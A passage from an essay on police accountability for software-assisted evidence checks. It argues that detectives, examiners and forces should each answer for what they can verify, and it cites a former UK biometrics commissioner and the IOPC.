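The known cases may also make human checking look more effective than it is. They were discovered because journalists, lawyers and relatives could understand the error. If a detective drops a truthful witness because of an outdated reference library, probably nobody will find out.

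Those who want a named person to be responsible can answer that the police force should name someone competent. For the bar clip, that would be an examiner, and the detective would only have to refer the file. This works if the detective refers files according to fixed rules rather than suspicion, and if the force has enough examiners.

If responsibility moves from the detective to "the system", vendors, commanders and software buyers can each blame someone else. Sampson (2026), a former UK biometrics commissioner, argues in *A New Year's resolution for AI* that police must take responsibility for the flaws of whatever they buy or build, and that their accountability begins before the purchase. The IOPC (2026) has warned that well-meaning officers could face dismissal because their force never made clear what it allows. Punishing those officers would do little to clarify the rules.

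It is better to make people responsible for what they can check. The detective answers for the facts of the case, such as where the clip came from and when the phone last updated. An examiner answers for the technical conclusion. The force answers for validating that version of the software, keeping the library current and giving people time to check. When signing, the detective should state what they did and did not check: "I confirmed with the witness that the phone updated a week before the fight. I did not assess the file's structure, and I have sent it to an examiner."
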